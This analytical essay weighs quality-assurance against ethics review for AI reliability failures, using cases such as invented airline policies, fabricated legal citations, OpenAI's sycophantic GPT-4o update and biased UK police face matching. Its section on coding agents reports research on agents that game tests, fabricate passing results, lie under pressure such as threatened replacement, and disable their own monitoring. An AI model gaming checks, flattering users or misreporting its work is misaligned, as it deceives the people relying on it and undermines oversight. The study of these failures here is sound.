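If the quality team won the argument, the company would judge the assistant mainly by its accuracy. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) warn in *Beyond Accuracy* that this could backfire because of what they call the accuracy paradox: the more often a system is right, the more people trust it without checking, and the less protected they are when it is wrong. They don't oppose improving accuracy, but they object to regulators and companies treating it as the main test of whether hallucination has been dealt with.

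The number of misled customers depends on the error rate and on the share of customers who don't check. If the assistant invents a policy in 2% of its million monthly answers and half of the customers look up the real policy, the other half, 10,000 people, are misled. If engineers then cut the rate to 0.5% and only 10% of customers still check, 4,500 people are misled, so the repair was worth making despite the loss of caution. But if 80% had been checking at first, only 4,000 people would have been misled before the repair, and the more accurate assistant would mislead 500 more.

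Cutting the error rate to a quarter can therefore backfire in this way only if more than three-quarters of users were checking beforehand. Few airline customers are likely to be that careful. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer even though it linked to the correct rule. The paradox is more worrying for lawyers and doctors, whose professions expect them to verify what they use. Li and colleagues make a conceptual argument and don't measure how quickly checking declines, so it is unclear how often the total harm would rise.

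Other parts of their objection don't depend on how many people check. An assistant can steer a customer toward an expensive ticket using only true statements, and an accuracy test wouldn't detect this. A simple accuracy score also gives every error the same weight. Li and colleagues mention a Norwegian man who asked ChatGPT about himself and was falsely told that he had murdered his children. That answer would count the same as a wrong baggage fee. Adding a severity column would distinguish the two errors, but detecting the truthful sales pitch requires a rule about manipulation, which an ethics reviewer is more likely to think of.

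Measuring accuracy can also directly encourage fabrication if declining to answer earns no credit. Suppose a test has 1,000 policy questions and the library covers 975 of them. One version of the assistant guesses at the other 25 and gets five right, because a 30-day refund window is a common rule. Another version says it can't find a policy and transfers the customer to a person.

| | Correct | Invented | Transferred | Accuracy | Score if each invention costs a point |
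|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 980 | 20 | 0 | 98.0% | 960 |
| Declines | 975 | 0 | 25 | 97.5% | 975 |

A manager who compared only the accuracy scores would choose the assistant that invents 20,000 policies a month. If engineers used the same score to train the model, they would teach it to guess, because a guess can gain a point but never lose one. If each wrong answer loses a point, guessing raises the expected score only when the model has a better than even chance of being right. With a penalty of three points, that chance must be above 75%.

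Claude Mythos 5.1 is an example of this trade-off. Anthropic found that it declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, which left its net score slightly lower. Counting only correct answers would have shown an improvement. The result doesn't show that a scoring rule caused the change.

An assistant that transferred every customer would never invent a policy, but it would be useless. The quality team therefore has to record the share of questions transferred alongside the failure rate, and someone has to decide how many unnecessary transfers are acceptable to prevent one invented policy. That number depends on the questions. Kelly and colleagues count a refusal as a failure, which lowers Claude Opus 5.5's strict score from 67.4% to 63.0%. Their rule makes sense when the task is to count coffee mugs, but if the airline applied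 it to questions about bereavement fares, it would penalize the assistant for transferring a grieving customer to someone who knows the answer.

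## What gets fixed

The third premise of the argument against ethics review is that an organization fixes what it measures. If so, a quality team that tracks the customer-service assistant's failure rate would likely fix the assistant, while an ethics committee with a folder of complaints would likely leave most of the assistant's 20,000 invented policies a month uncorrected. The evidence is mixed, partly because companies have quickly fixed some failures they weren't measuring.

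### Corrective action step by step

Quality teams usually contain a failure before they can explain it. If 8 of the 20 invented policies in the analysts' sample concern refunds, engineers can send every refund question to a human agent that same day, which cuts invented policies from about 670 a day to 400. But if refunds make up a tenth of the million monthly questions, the agents receive 100,000 extra questions a month, which is too expensive for the company to keep up for long.

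The engineers then look for the cause. Besides the 14 cases with no page in the policy library, they find four in which the assistant used an outdated page and two in which it misread the right one. They could add 14 pages and end the investigation, but someone should first ask why the pages were missing. Perhaps the pricing department publishes new rules on the company intranet and nobody tells the person who maintains the library. If so, the next price change will leave new gaps.

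The engineers therefore make the assistant transfer the customer when its search finds nothing, and the company stops the pricing department from publishing a rule until someone has updated the library. The organizational change probably matters more in the long run, and it needs an owner with authority over both departments.

A regression test checks that a change has fixed the known failures without breaking what used to work. The engineers write five versions of each of the 20 failed questions and ask each version ten times, for 1,000 runs. They also rerun several hundred questions that the assistant used to answer correctly, because it may now transfer customers too readily. Even a perfect result wouldn't show the new failure rate, since the engineers knew the questions when they designed the repair. To measure that rate, they need a fresh random sample. In this example, five of the 1,000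 answers sampled contain invented information, or 0.5%.

The analysts check for recurrence weeks later, ideally after another price change. They draw 1,000 new answers and treat 12 or more inventions as a sign that the failure is back. With this threshold, they will raise a false alarm in about one check in 200 if the true rate is still 0.5%, and miss the failure about one time in 50 if the rate has returned to 2%. ISO's corrective-action clause requires a company to review whether its action worked, but the company has to design a test like this itself.

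Engineers need a failure rate only for the later steps. An engineer could find the missing pages from a dozen complaint letters, so an ethics committee's folder of letters might be enough to start a good repair, but not to tell whether the repair had worked.

### What an ethics committee can order

An ethics committee may respond with a new principle, staff training, a disclaimer or a ban on some use of the system. The table uses made-up figures to compare these responses with the engineers' repair. In this example, 10% of customers check the real policy, and an invented policy misleads every other customer who receives one.

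| Response | Invented policies a month | Customers misled a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 18,000 |
| New honesty principle, or training for support staff | 20,000 | 18,000 |
| Disclaimer that raises the share who check to 20% | 20,000 | 16,000 |
| Ban on answering refund questions | 12,000 | 10,800 |
| Repair that cuts the rate to 0.5% | 5,000 | 4,500 |

The second row is a little unfair, because an engineer could cite the honesty principle when asking for a budget, and trained support staff might notice invented policies sooner. But neither changes the assistant directly. The disclaimer helps some customers by prompting them to check the assistant's answers, which gives them more work.

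A ban is much stronger. It is the only sensible response to software that claims to detect criminality from a face, but if the committee banned the assistant from answering any policy question, it would end most of the assistant's usefulness along with the made-up answers.

The committee could also order both the repair and the fresh sample, and get the same result as a quality team. Quality teams choose weak responses too, such as "retrain the staff", which is common on corrective-action forms. The table gives a reason to prefer some responses over others, whichever office chooses them.

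### The cost of waiting

If complaints arrive at random and the committee meets once a month, a complaint waits half a month on average before the committee reviews it. In that time, the assistant invents about 10,000 more policies. If a complaint arrives the day after a meeting, the assistant invents nearly 20,000 before the next one.

Not all of these are a cost of the delay, because the repaired assistant would still have invented some. The avoidable number is the wait multiplied by the monthly volume and by the improvement in the failure rate:

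0.5 months × 1,000,000 answers × (0.02 − 0.005) = 7,500 invented policies

A weekly meeting would reduce this to about 1,750. A monthly committee's total rises by 3,500 if members need their papers a week in advance, and by another 15,000 if the committee asks the product team for more information and postpones the case to the next meeting.

These delays come from waiting for scheduled meetings, so engineers who met monthly to approve software changes would cause them too. An ethics committee can avoid most of the delay if its chair can order containment by phone. Committees with senior or outside members may be harder to convene, but there seem to be no figures comparing how long the two kinds of review take. Delay also matters less for a small system. An assistant that gives 1,000 answers a month would invent about ten policies during the average wait, and a committee might reasonably take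 that long to decide whether to use it at all.

### Responses that reach the news

The broadest evidence on how people actually respond to AI incidents comes from *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), first posted in March. The study took 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's monitor, with one news article for each. It used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to list any responses described in each article, and found none in 2,803 articles (29%).

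The model then gave each of the 6,893 remaining entries up to five labels, 23,994 in total. Most of the labels came from an MIT taxonomy that *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) built from 831 measures recommended in earlier documents. That taxonomy covers what organizations are advised to do, so Popchanovska and colleagues added responses they found in the news, such as lawsuits, compensation and denial.

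Operational measures, including investigations, testing and recovery, made up 30% to 35% of the labels, depending on the database. Transparency measures, such as reporting the incident, made up 26% to 30%. Legal and regulatory action made up about 12% in AIAAIC and 15% in the OECD's monitor. Technical safeguards and internal governance, including changes to company policy, together made up only about 15% in each database.

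Counting incidents instead of labels makes legal action look more common, at 34% to 45% of the classified incidents. Restrictions, such as switching off a feature, appeared in 20% to 25%.

Popchanovska and colleagues warn that their data probably underrepresents internal engineering work, because lawsuits are public and often newsworthy, while repairs such as adding a missing policy page are rarely reported. The data therefore don't establish that organizations are more likely to end up in court than to repair their systems. The labels also cover both promised and completed actions, so a company that announces an investigation is counted even if it never finishes it.

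The labeling was fairly consistent. Two people independently labeled 300 entries, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.76, where 1 is perfect. The model's labels agreed with each person's slightly more than the two people's labels agreed with each other. However, all three worked from category names without definitions, so the test mostly shows that they interpreted the names similarly.

The study can't settle the third premise because it did not record whether anyone had measured a failure rate, whether an ethics office handled the case, or whether the response worked. The cases it traces in detail are more useful. Five entries concerned lawyers who cited court decisions that AI had invented. All five had legal consequences, but none of the articles reported a restriction on the AI tool or a lasting change in how a law firm worked. One lawyer promised to verify ChatGPT's output, and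 one firm dismissed the clerk who had prepared the filing.

### Invented citations in court

Courts treat a citation invented by AI as the lawyer's misconduct. This is partly right, because although the AI fabricated the case, the lawyer signed the brief without checking it. In US federal courts, Rule 11 requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before they file, and judges may punish those who don't. *Mata v. Avianca*, the case that made the problem famous, ended in June 2023 with a $5,000 penalty.

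In *Harboring No Hallucinations*, Rodriguez (2026) reviewed 50 federal cases with individual penalties of 250 to 7,500 dollars, and argues that these penalties have failed to deter lawyers from filing invented citations. Some judges agree. In a case where a lawyer had filed such citations on three occasions, a federal court in Indiana said that earlier penalties "have evidently failed to act as a deterrent".

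The usual evidence is a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, which lists court decisions about AI-invented material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions worldwide at the end of December 2025. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reported 2,184 by October 10, 2026. People representing themselves account for 885 of the 1,492 US entries. They have no law license to lose, and many have probably never heard of *Mata*.

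Vaquill's count of US entries involving lawyers is therefore a better guide to whether professional punishment works:

| Year | US entries involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to October 10 | 361 |

At that pace, 2026 would end with about 465 entries, a little more than twice the 2025 figure, after a fifteenfold rise the year before. The slowdown could mean that sanctions are beginning to work, that lawyers' use of AI is growing more slowly, or that recent decisions haven't reached the database yet.

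None of these figures is a failure rate. Rodriguez cites a 2025 survey in which 54% of lawyers at private US firms used generative AI for at least one purpose, but nobody knows how many briefs they wrote with it. If AI-assisted briefs increased fivefold while cases doubled, the share that led to a case fell by 60%. Judges and opposing lawyers also now know to look for fake citations, which raises the count even if lawyers have become more careful.

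Punishment might still change the punished lawyer's behavior. The legal writing expert Bryan Garner argues in the ABA Journal that a lawyer who has paid such a penalty is unlikely to skip the checks again. This is plausible, but a warning alone is not always enough. The New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* describes a case in which more than half of the fabricated citations came after the problem was known. A good test would compare the later filings of lawyers who had paid a penalty with those of similar lawyers who had only been warned, but no such study seems to exist.

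Courts have become harsher. The law firm Steptoe reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi removed all four lawyers from a case in which both sides had filed invented citations, and barred two of them from her district for two years. It is too early to know whether penalties like these work better than fines.

To strengthen deterrence, Rodriguez would abolish the 21-day grace period in which a lawyer can withdraw a filing after the other side threatens to seek sanctions. Abolishing it would make punishment more certain but remove a reason to correct the mistake promptly. Artigliere and Hamilton (2025), in *Reasonable or Overreach?*, want courts to distinguish reckless misconduct from honest mistakes, and question whether harsh sanctions are justified when the practical harm is usually small.

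An inquiry that focuses on blame can also end without a remedy. In one New York case, a lawyer filed a motion citing three invented decisions. Because the judge had raised the matter himself, that circuit's rules required proof of bad faith for sanctions. The judge found at most "extreme carelessness" and imposed none.

Training and written policies also have limits. Markus Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who led the AI subcommittee at a firm with written rules on AI and over 200 trained staff. When he learned that quotations in his brief did not exist, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but still misdescribed the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. Refunding one customer without stopping the assistant from inventing the same policy again similarly leaves the underlying error in place.

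A quality engineer would want a check that works even when the lawyer is tired or overconfident. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a state court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited. Software could check that the authorities exist, and Charlotin has built an automated reference checker. Checking that a real case supports the argument still takes a careful reader.

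Buying a specialized research tool doesn't remove the need for such checks. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that look up documents before answering. If the errors were independent, a lawyer who asked ten questions would have about an 84% chance of getting at least one hallucination, even at the 17% rate.

### Deloitte's refund and CNET's corrections

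A client who receives a defective report can ask for its money back without proving that anyone acted in bad faith. In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund part of the price of a 440,000-dollar report for the Australian government after admitting that it had used generative AI to help produce the report. A corrected version had replaced the July original on September 26. Deloitte had fixed faulty citations and reference entries and rewritten an inaccurate summary of a court case. The changes did not affect the report's findings or recommendations, according to a note in the corrected version quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

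The refund and the new citations dealt with the immediate effects. They don't show whether Deloitte changed how it checks its reports, or whether it rechecked other reports written with AI. It may have done both without announcing it.

After errors appeared in AI-written articles on the technology news site CNET, the site eventually corrected more than half of those articles, according to reports that Popchanovska and colleagues traced. Its parent company also paused AI-generated articles, although CNET was soon reportedly preparing to use the tool again. The corrections resemble the search for similar cases in a quality system. But an editor worried about the site's honesty could have ordered the same search, so it would have made little difference whether the errors were labeled an ethics problem or a reliability problem.

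Invented references keep appearing in official documents. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 10 failures of credibility in law, policy, journalism and formal documents among the 109 incidents added to the AI Incident Database between February and April 2026. One involved South Africa's draft national AI policy, which reportedly cited fictitious sources.

Willison also mentions a less common remedy, which is to make the false claim true. ChatGPT repeatedly generated the false claim that the sheet music service Soundslice could import guitar notation typed as plain text. So many people tried it that the company built the feature. An airline could likewise adopt the 60-day refund window its assistant described, but doing this for 20,000 policies a month would be impractical.

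### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, reinforce their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. No test had measured this failure, but OpenAI contained it quickly. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

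OpenAI's own account of its earlier decision to release the model supports the third premise. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company's admission that it had no specific evaluation tracking sycophancy before deployment. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt slightly off", but OpenAI had no measurement of that concern. It did have favorable results from people who tried the update, and it went ahead with the release.

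The likely cause was also a measurement, in this case users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* explains that OpenAI had trained the model too heavily on these ratings, which weakened other signals that had kept sycophancy in check. The ratings were easy to collect but were a poor measure of whether the answers were good for anyone, because people tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

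In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised several repairs, including changes to training and more testing by users before release. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* reports that in a later review, OpenAI conceded that its testing of general behavior had been "less robust and formalized" than its other safety work, and said it would treat behavior problems as reasons to block a launch. The problems it listed included hallucination, deception, reliability and personality. OpenAI also said it would act on qualitative warnings even when user tests looked good.

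OpenAI did the reverse of what the argument against ethics review recommends. It put reliability under safety review, with problems such as deception, to give it more weight. Its promise isn't evidence that it has since stopped a launch for this reason. But a broader category can help, because engineers who suspect a problem they can't yet measure may be taken more seriously there.

### Blame and error reports in medicine

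No published study appears to isolate the effect of calling an AI failure an ethics problem on how organizations fix it. The nearest evidence comes from medicine, where people have long argued about whether to treat mistakes as personal wrongdoing or as faults in how hospitals organize care.

Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) compared medication errors in eight hospital nursing units with the quality of each unit's leadership and teamwork. Edmondson expected well-led units to have fewer errors, but they had more recorded errors. A second researcher, who did not know the error figures, then visited the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. The most open units tended to have the highest recorded error rates. Nurses in the less open units were probably hiding their errors, though the sample was small and the study was not an experiment.

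A larger example comes from Danish aviation. A 2001 law protected air traffic controllers from punishment for mistakes they reported and kept their reports confidential. In the first year, reports rose from about 15 to more than 900. The law also made reporting compulsory, and there was no comparison group, so the increase can't all be attributed to the protection.

A rise in reports doesn't show whether errors have become more or less common. In a 2011 study, David Classen and colleagues systematically searched 795 patient records from three US hospitals and found 354 cases in which care had harmed a patient. The hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had picked up four. If staff had reported eight, the official count would have doubled even though the same number of patients had been harmed.

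Reports reduce errors only if someone uses them to find and fix the cause. Suppose the airline promises not to punish support agents who pass on bad answers, and reports of invented policies rise from 10 a month to 40. The engineers now have more examples, but the assistant still invents 20,000 policies a month until they fix the cause.

The medical evidence is only indirectly relevant to the ethics label. If "ethics" sounds like an accusation, agents may keep quiet about a fabrication, especially one they repeated to a customer. But an ethics office that guarantees confidentiality might hear about more failures than an engineering manager who gives people poor reviews for bugs. The threat of punishment probably affects reporting more than the name of the office does, at least when nobody has deliberately deceived anyone.

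Courts already use a version of this idea. Vaquill describes several orders in which judges wrote that lawyers would probably, or might, have received a lighter penalty if they had promptly admitted their invented citations. That gives lawyers a reason to be honest once caught, but less reason to report an error nobody has noticed.

### Compensation without proof of fault

Product liability law can compensate people for a defect without deciding who was to blame. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, explicitly includes software and AI systems. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Jake Moffatt, by contrast, won his case against Air Canada because the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care.

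A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, they presume the product was defective. Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects caused by software updates they control. A company therefore has good reason to retest its assistant after each update and keep the results.

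The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so a customer who bought a ticket because of an invented refund rule would need another kind of claim. A passenger who became ill after following an invented rule about carrying insulin could qualify. That claim could still be disputed, because the directive's introductory text states that information is not a product. The passenger would have to argue that the software was defective, not just that its answer was false.

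## Errors that are also wrongs

The last premise of the argument against ethics review is that such review gives reliability failures a weaker owner than quality assurance does, measures less and fixes less. This is most plausible for a failure like a missing refund page, where everyone agrees on what went wrong and wants it repaired. It is less plausible when an error also wrongs someone, because engineers can describe the defect accurately and still leave out what the person is complaining about.

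Three questions help to identify such cases:

- Did anyone know? If engineers learn of a fault from a customer's letter, the company has a defect. If managers had already seen the figures and carried on, someone also made a decision.
- Who bears the errors? A 2% failure rate means something different if nearly all the failures reach the same group of people.
- Would a lower failure rate settle the complaint? A person who would object even to a system that never made a mistake wants something other than a repair.

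No single answer proves that someone did wrong. Companies knowingly release software with bugs all the time, and most of those bugs wrong nobody.

### A police database with unequal errors

Police forces across the UK can use software to compare a photo of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a doorbell camera, with about 19 million custody photos in a national database. Forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software scores how similar two faces are, and police can set a threshold below which it returns no match. Lowering the threshold finds more of the people police are looking for but also produces more false matches.

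The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test with photos of 401 people and a database of about 180,000 images. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, or 99.9%. The testers also searched for people who were not in the database, so that any match was false. At a threshold of 0.8, the results depended heavily on who was in the submitted photo:

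| Person in the photo | Searches with a false match |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The rates for men (1.5%) and women (3.8%) imply an average of about 2.7%. Someone who saw only that average would not guess that the rate for Black women was more than 200 times the rate for White people. The testers point out that a false match directly affects people in the database, not the unknown person in the photo. Some people in the database are more likely than others to turn up as candidates.

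Police chiefs knew about the bias long before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces then complained about losing leads, because the share of searches with a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The chiefs reversed the change the following month. At 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would leave 10,500 more searches without a possible match, but the figures don't show how many of the lost matches were correct. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many people police had questioned by mistake.

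A lower failure rate would resolve much of the complaint about bias. At a threshold of 0.9, the software returned no false matches in 3,914 searches. It also found the right person less often, in 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for White people and 87% for Black people. Finding no false matches in that many searches is still consistent with an actual false match rate of up to about 0.08%. The real database is also around a hundred times larger than the test database, so it contains many more lookalikes.

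The Home Office has since bought a different algorithm. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, across a range of thresholds, the new algorithm found everyone in the test database and returned no false matches for any group. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test notes that the method and images were similar but not identical to those in the earlier test, so the two sets of results are only roughly comparable.

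However, a better algorithm can't settle the complaint about the reversal. Police chiefs went back to the lower threshold knowing that it meant more false matches for women and Black people. An engineer could record the threshold correctly and still leave out that choice.

The case is also evidence against the claim that ethics review measures less. The Home Office wanted to know whether the software treated groups fairly, so the testers split the results by race, age and gender, whereas an ordinary accuracy test might have reported only the 99.9% figure.

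While the replacement was being prepared, the police relied on trained staff to check every match and reissued the training. Inspectors later examined that safeguard. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes a November Guardian story, some investigators didn't know that a match is not evidence, and some acted on a match without enough further checks. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

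### A failure rate that the seller hides

Suppose the company bought its customer-service assistant from a vendor whose own tests had shown that the assistant invents a policy in 2% of answers. The vendor's sales staff said such errors were extremely rare. A rival vendor sells an equally unreliable assistant but discloses the 2% rate.

Engineers would write the same defect record for both products. But a company that knew the rate could have sent refund questions to human agents from the first day, warned its customers or bought something else. The vendor that hid the figure took away those options. Even if the vendor later cuts the rate to 0.1%, the company will still have bought the assistant on false information, and thousands of customers will already have acted on policies the assistant invented.

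Raji and colleagues include "falsified or overstated capabilities" in their taxonomy of product failures, so the vendor's claim does have a technical category. The category helps get the false claim on record. But the remedy is to correct the claim and compensate the people who relied on it, and no change to the model would do either.

A vendor could also avoid knowing. Reading 1,000 answers takes about 33 hours at two minutes each, so a vendor that sells to airlines has little excuse for never checking. The question about knowledge should therefore include what someone could have found out with little effort. This is close to Dobbe's point that developers shouldn't call a foreseeable harm unintended.

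Real cases are hard to find because a company that successfully hides its failure rate leaves no public record of hiding it. The police database is a fairly close example, although it belongs to the government and its managers may not have meant to hide anything. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner at the UK's data protection regulator said that the office had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. By then, police chiefs had known for more than a year. The regulator might have objected to the lower threshold if it had been told.

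### A system that works as specified

Police on London's railways tested live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watch list. They spent 320,000 pounds and scanned more than 500,000 faces, Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The system produced one false match and did not directly lead to any arrests.

One false match in 500,000 face scans is a rate of 0.0002%, which leaves engineers little to fix. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, would still object. His *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (2025) restates the group's view that the technology is too dangerous in police hands "whether it is fully accurate or not". A better algorithm could satisfy someone who thinks the harm lies in mistaken matches, but not someone who thinks it lies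 in scanning half a million people, nearly all of whom the police had no reason to look for.

People can be treated unequally even when a system makes no errors. Bot Mutiny reports that people from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those South Wales Police officers chose for face scans in 2025, compared with about 7% of the population. The general population may be the wrong comparison, since officers don't meet a random sample of it. But if the officers' choices are unfair, perfect face matching would not make them fairer.

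People can disagree even about the failure rate. In a trial in Western Australia, police scanned 1,380,882 faces, made 122 arrests and recorded nine incorrect alerts. That is one wrong alert per 153,000 faces, the figure a passer-by might care about more. But if each arrest came from one correct alert and there were no other alerts, about 7% of the alerts were wrong, which would matter to someone police had just stopped. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated their error rate.

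The British government has responded to the wider dispute by proposing legislation. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (November 2026), ministers propose specific powers and obligations for users of the technology and an independent body that can enforce standards. The consultation found public support for a dedicated law but disagreement about its contents. Neither a quality team nor a police force's ethics committee acting alone could settle that disagreement.

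The rail trial is relevant because a quality team could investigate a passenger's complaint, correctly find no defect and close the case. The trial doesn't strictly refute the premise, which concerns reliability failures.

### An agent that reports tests it never ran

Programmers increasingly give whole tasks to AI agents, which write code, run it and report back. Suppose an agent reports that all 214 tests passed, but the log shows that it never ran them. Researchers distinguish three explanations, each of which leaves different traces:

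| Explanation | What an investigator might find | A likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The agent ran the wrong command or misread the output | Clearer tools or a more capable model |
| Reward-driven gaming | The agent rewrote the tests or hard-coded the expected answers | Hidden tests, and training that doesn't reward a pass alone |
| Deception | A tool told the agent that the tests could not run, and it then reported a pass | Independent checks, and training that rewards honest reports |

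Researchers often test for gaming with tasks that an agent can appear to complete without doing the work. The ImpossibleBench benchmark gives agents tests that contradict the written instructions. An agent that follows the instructions must fail those tests, so a pass is evidence of cheating. *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark, uses hidden tests, monitors the test files for changes and inspects the code. Agents gamed its nine ambiguous problems far more often than its 145 clear ones, which suggests that a vague specification may be part of the cause, though nine problems is a small sample.

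Deception is harder to establish because the researcher needs evidence of what information the agent had. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent the relevant facts and checks whether it misrepresents them. For example, the agent reports that it has downloaded a file after a tool call shows that the file does not exist. A wrong answer alone would not count as deception, because the agent might have been unable to solve the task.

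Researchers built 1,532 pairs of tasks. The two versions in a pair have the same facts and tools, but one adds an inducement, such as a warning that a missed deadline may lead to the agent's replacement. Across nine models, the average rate of deception with an inducement was 37% in coding, 51% in tasks that used other tools and 87% in long projects. In coding, the inducement raised the rate from 1.6% to 31.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 20.4% to 64.4% for Claude Opus 5.

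A language model judged the agents' behavior, and its verdicts matched the combined verdict of human reviewers in 97 of 100 sampled cases. The figure for long projects is still open to doubt, because an agent that received a correction 50 steps earlier may have lost track of it, and the judge could then mistake an error for deception. In another experiment, when the researchers increased the number of inducements from one to four, Claude Opus 5's deception rate fell from 58.7% to 19.3%, and it refused more than twice as often. A company that tests its agent only with blatant inducements may therefore underestimate how often it deceives.

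Gaming and deception can also occur together. An agent might learn to claim success because training rewarded the claim. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) examines agents that set up software projects and build fake replacements for missing components so that the tests pass. Telling the agents not to do this reduced the fabrication but did not stop it, and some agents broke rules they had just quoted. The samples were small, and quoting a rule shows that an agent had the information but not why it broke the rule. Developers can also be unsure why an agent misbehaves. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers an October report in which OpenAI said it had no "satisfying explanation" for the behavior of an agent that falsely denied its actions.

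Whatever the explanation, the most useful repair is for the company to have a separate server run the tests and attach the results, so that nobody has to rely on the agent's report of them. Xu and colleagues found the least induced deception in software engineering, and they suggest that executable tests may be the reason.

The errors affect people who use the finished software. Fewer false reports would help them and would probably settle a complaint about an ordinary error, but not a complaint that the developer knew about the false reports and advertised the agent as trustworthy. What the developer knew and disclosed therefore matters even if nobody can decide whether the agent "lied".

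### Filing a wrong as a bug

People who argue against ethics review warn about treating defects as wrongs, but an organization can also treat a wrong as only a defect. A bug report describes what a system does, so it can easily leave out what someone decided. The Home Office wrote that the police algorithm was more likely to include some groups incorrectly "in a limited set of circumstances". The APCC, which represents police and crime commissioners, called the problem "a concerning in-built bias". Both descriptions fit the test results. But "circumstances" suggests conditions outside the police's control, although the police choose the threshold themselves.

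Quality assurance can also treat harm to people as acceptable if the overall error rate is low enough. Suppose the customer-service assistant gives a million answers a month and is allowed to invent at most one policy per 1,000 answers. It invents 750 policies in the 50,000 answers about wheelchair assistance, a rate of 1.5%, and only 190 in the other 950,000. The total of 940 is within the limit, so the analysts record no nonconformity, although disabled passengers and their companions receive about 80% of the invented policies.

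Filing a wrong as a bug has advantages. Engineers may repair it sooner, and staff may report it more readily if the report doesn't accuse a colleague. People in the police database would probably benefit more from an algorithm that makes no false matches than from a finding about who was to blame for the old one. But repairing one system doesn't prevent the next manager from making the same choice with another.

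The police case is also an imperfect example of misfiling. The chiefs mentioned bias in their own documents, and noted that the higher threshold reduced it but harmed "operational effectiveness". They knew fairness was at stake and decided that the leads mattered more. An ethics label would have changed little unless someone independent had been able to keep the higher threshold in place. The evidence comes from one journalistic investigation, and nobody seems to have counted how often organizations file wrongs as bugs.

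### Double filing

An organization doesn't have to choose one label. Under double filing, every failure gets a defect record with an owner, a failure rate and a check that the repair worked. The failure also goes to an ethics committee if it meets a trigger that the organization wrote down in advance. A company might use these triggers, with numbers to suit its size:

- Someone in the company has known about the failure for 30 days and has not told the people who rely on the system.
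- The failure rate for one group is at least twice the average.
- The person complaining would still object if the system never made a mistake.
- A single cause has misled more than 1,000 people in a month.
- An agent's reports contradict its logs.

None of these requires proof of intent. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, left intent out of their triggers because people can rarely establish it when they first sort an incident. International health rules likewise require countries to report certain outbreaks whether or not someone caused them deliberately.

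Gomez and colleagues designed triggers for an international response, so their thresholds don't suit a refund assistant, but the weaknesses they found are relevant. They worked through ten incidents and found that triggers often miss harms that are small individually but large in total. EU rules for financial firms address this by requiring them to combine computer incidents that have the same cause. Triggers that require confirmed harm also fail when a developer can see the dangerous event but not what happens afterwards. For continuing harms with no clear start or end, the researchers recommend setting a tolerance and acting when the rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally. They applied the framework themselves, and other assessors might have got different results.

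Applied to the four cases, double filing would divide the work like this:

| Case | Defect record | Trigger | Question for the committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police database | False matches by group at each threshold | Unequal rates, and knowledge without disclosure | May police accept more false matches to get more leads? |
| Vendor that hides its failure rate | A 2% rate of invented policies | Knowledge without disclosure | Who withheld the figure, and what does the vendor owe its customers? |
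| Rail trial | One false match | The complaint would survive perfect accuracy | Should police scan crowds at all? |
| Coding agent | Reports that contradict the logs | Contradiction between report and log | What has the developer told its customers, and which tasks may the agent do? |

The rail trial shows that if only failures can lead to a referral, a complaint about a system that works perfectly never reaches the committee. People therefore need a way to object without first finding a defect.

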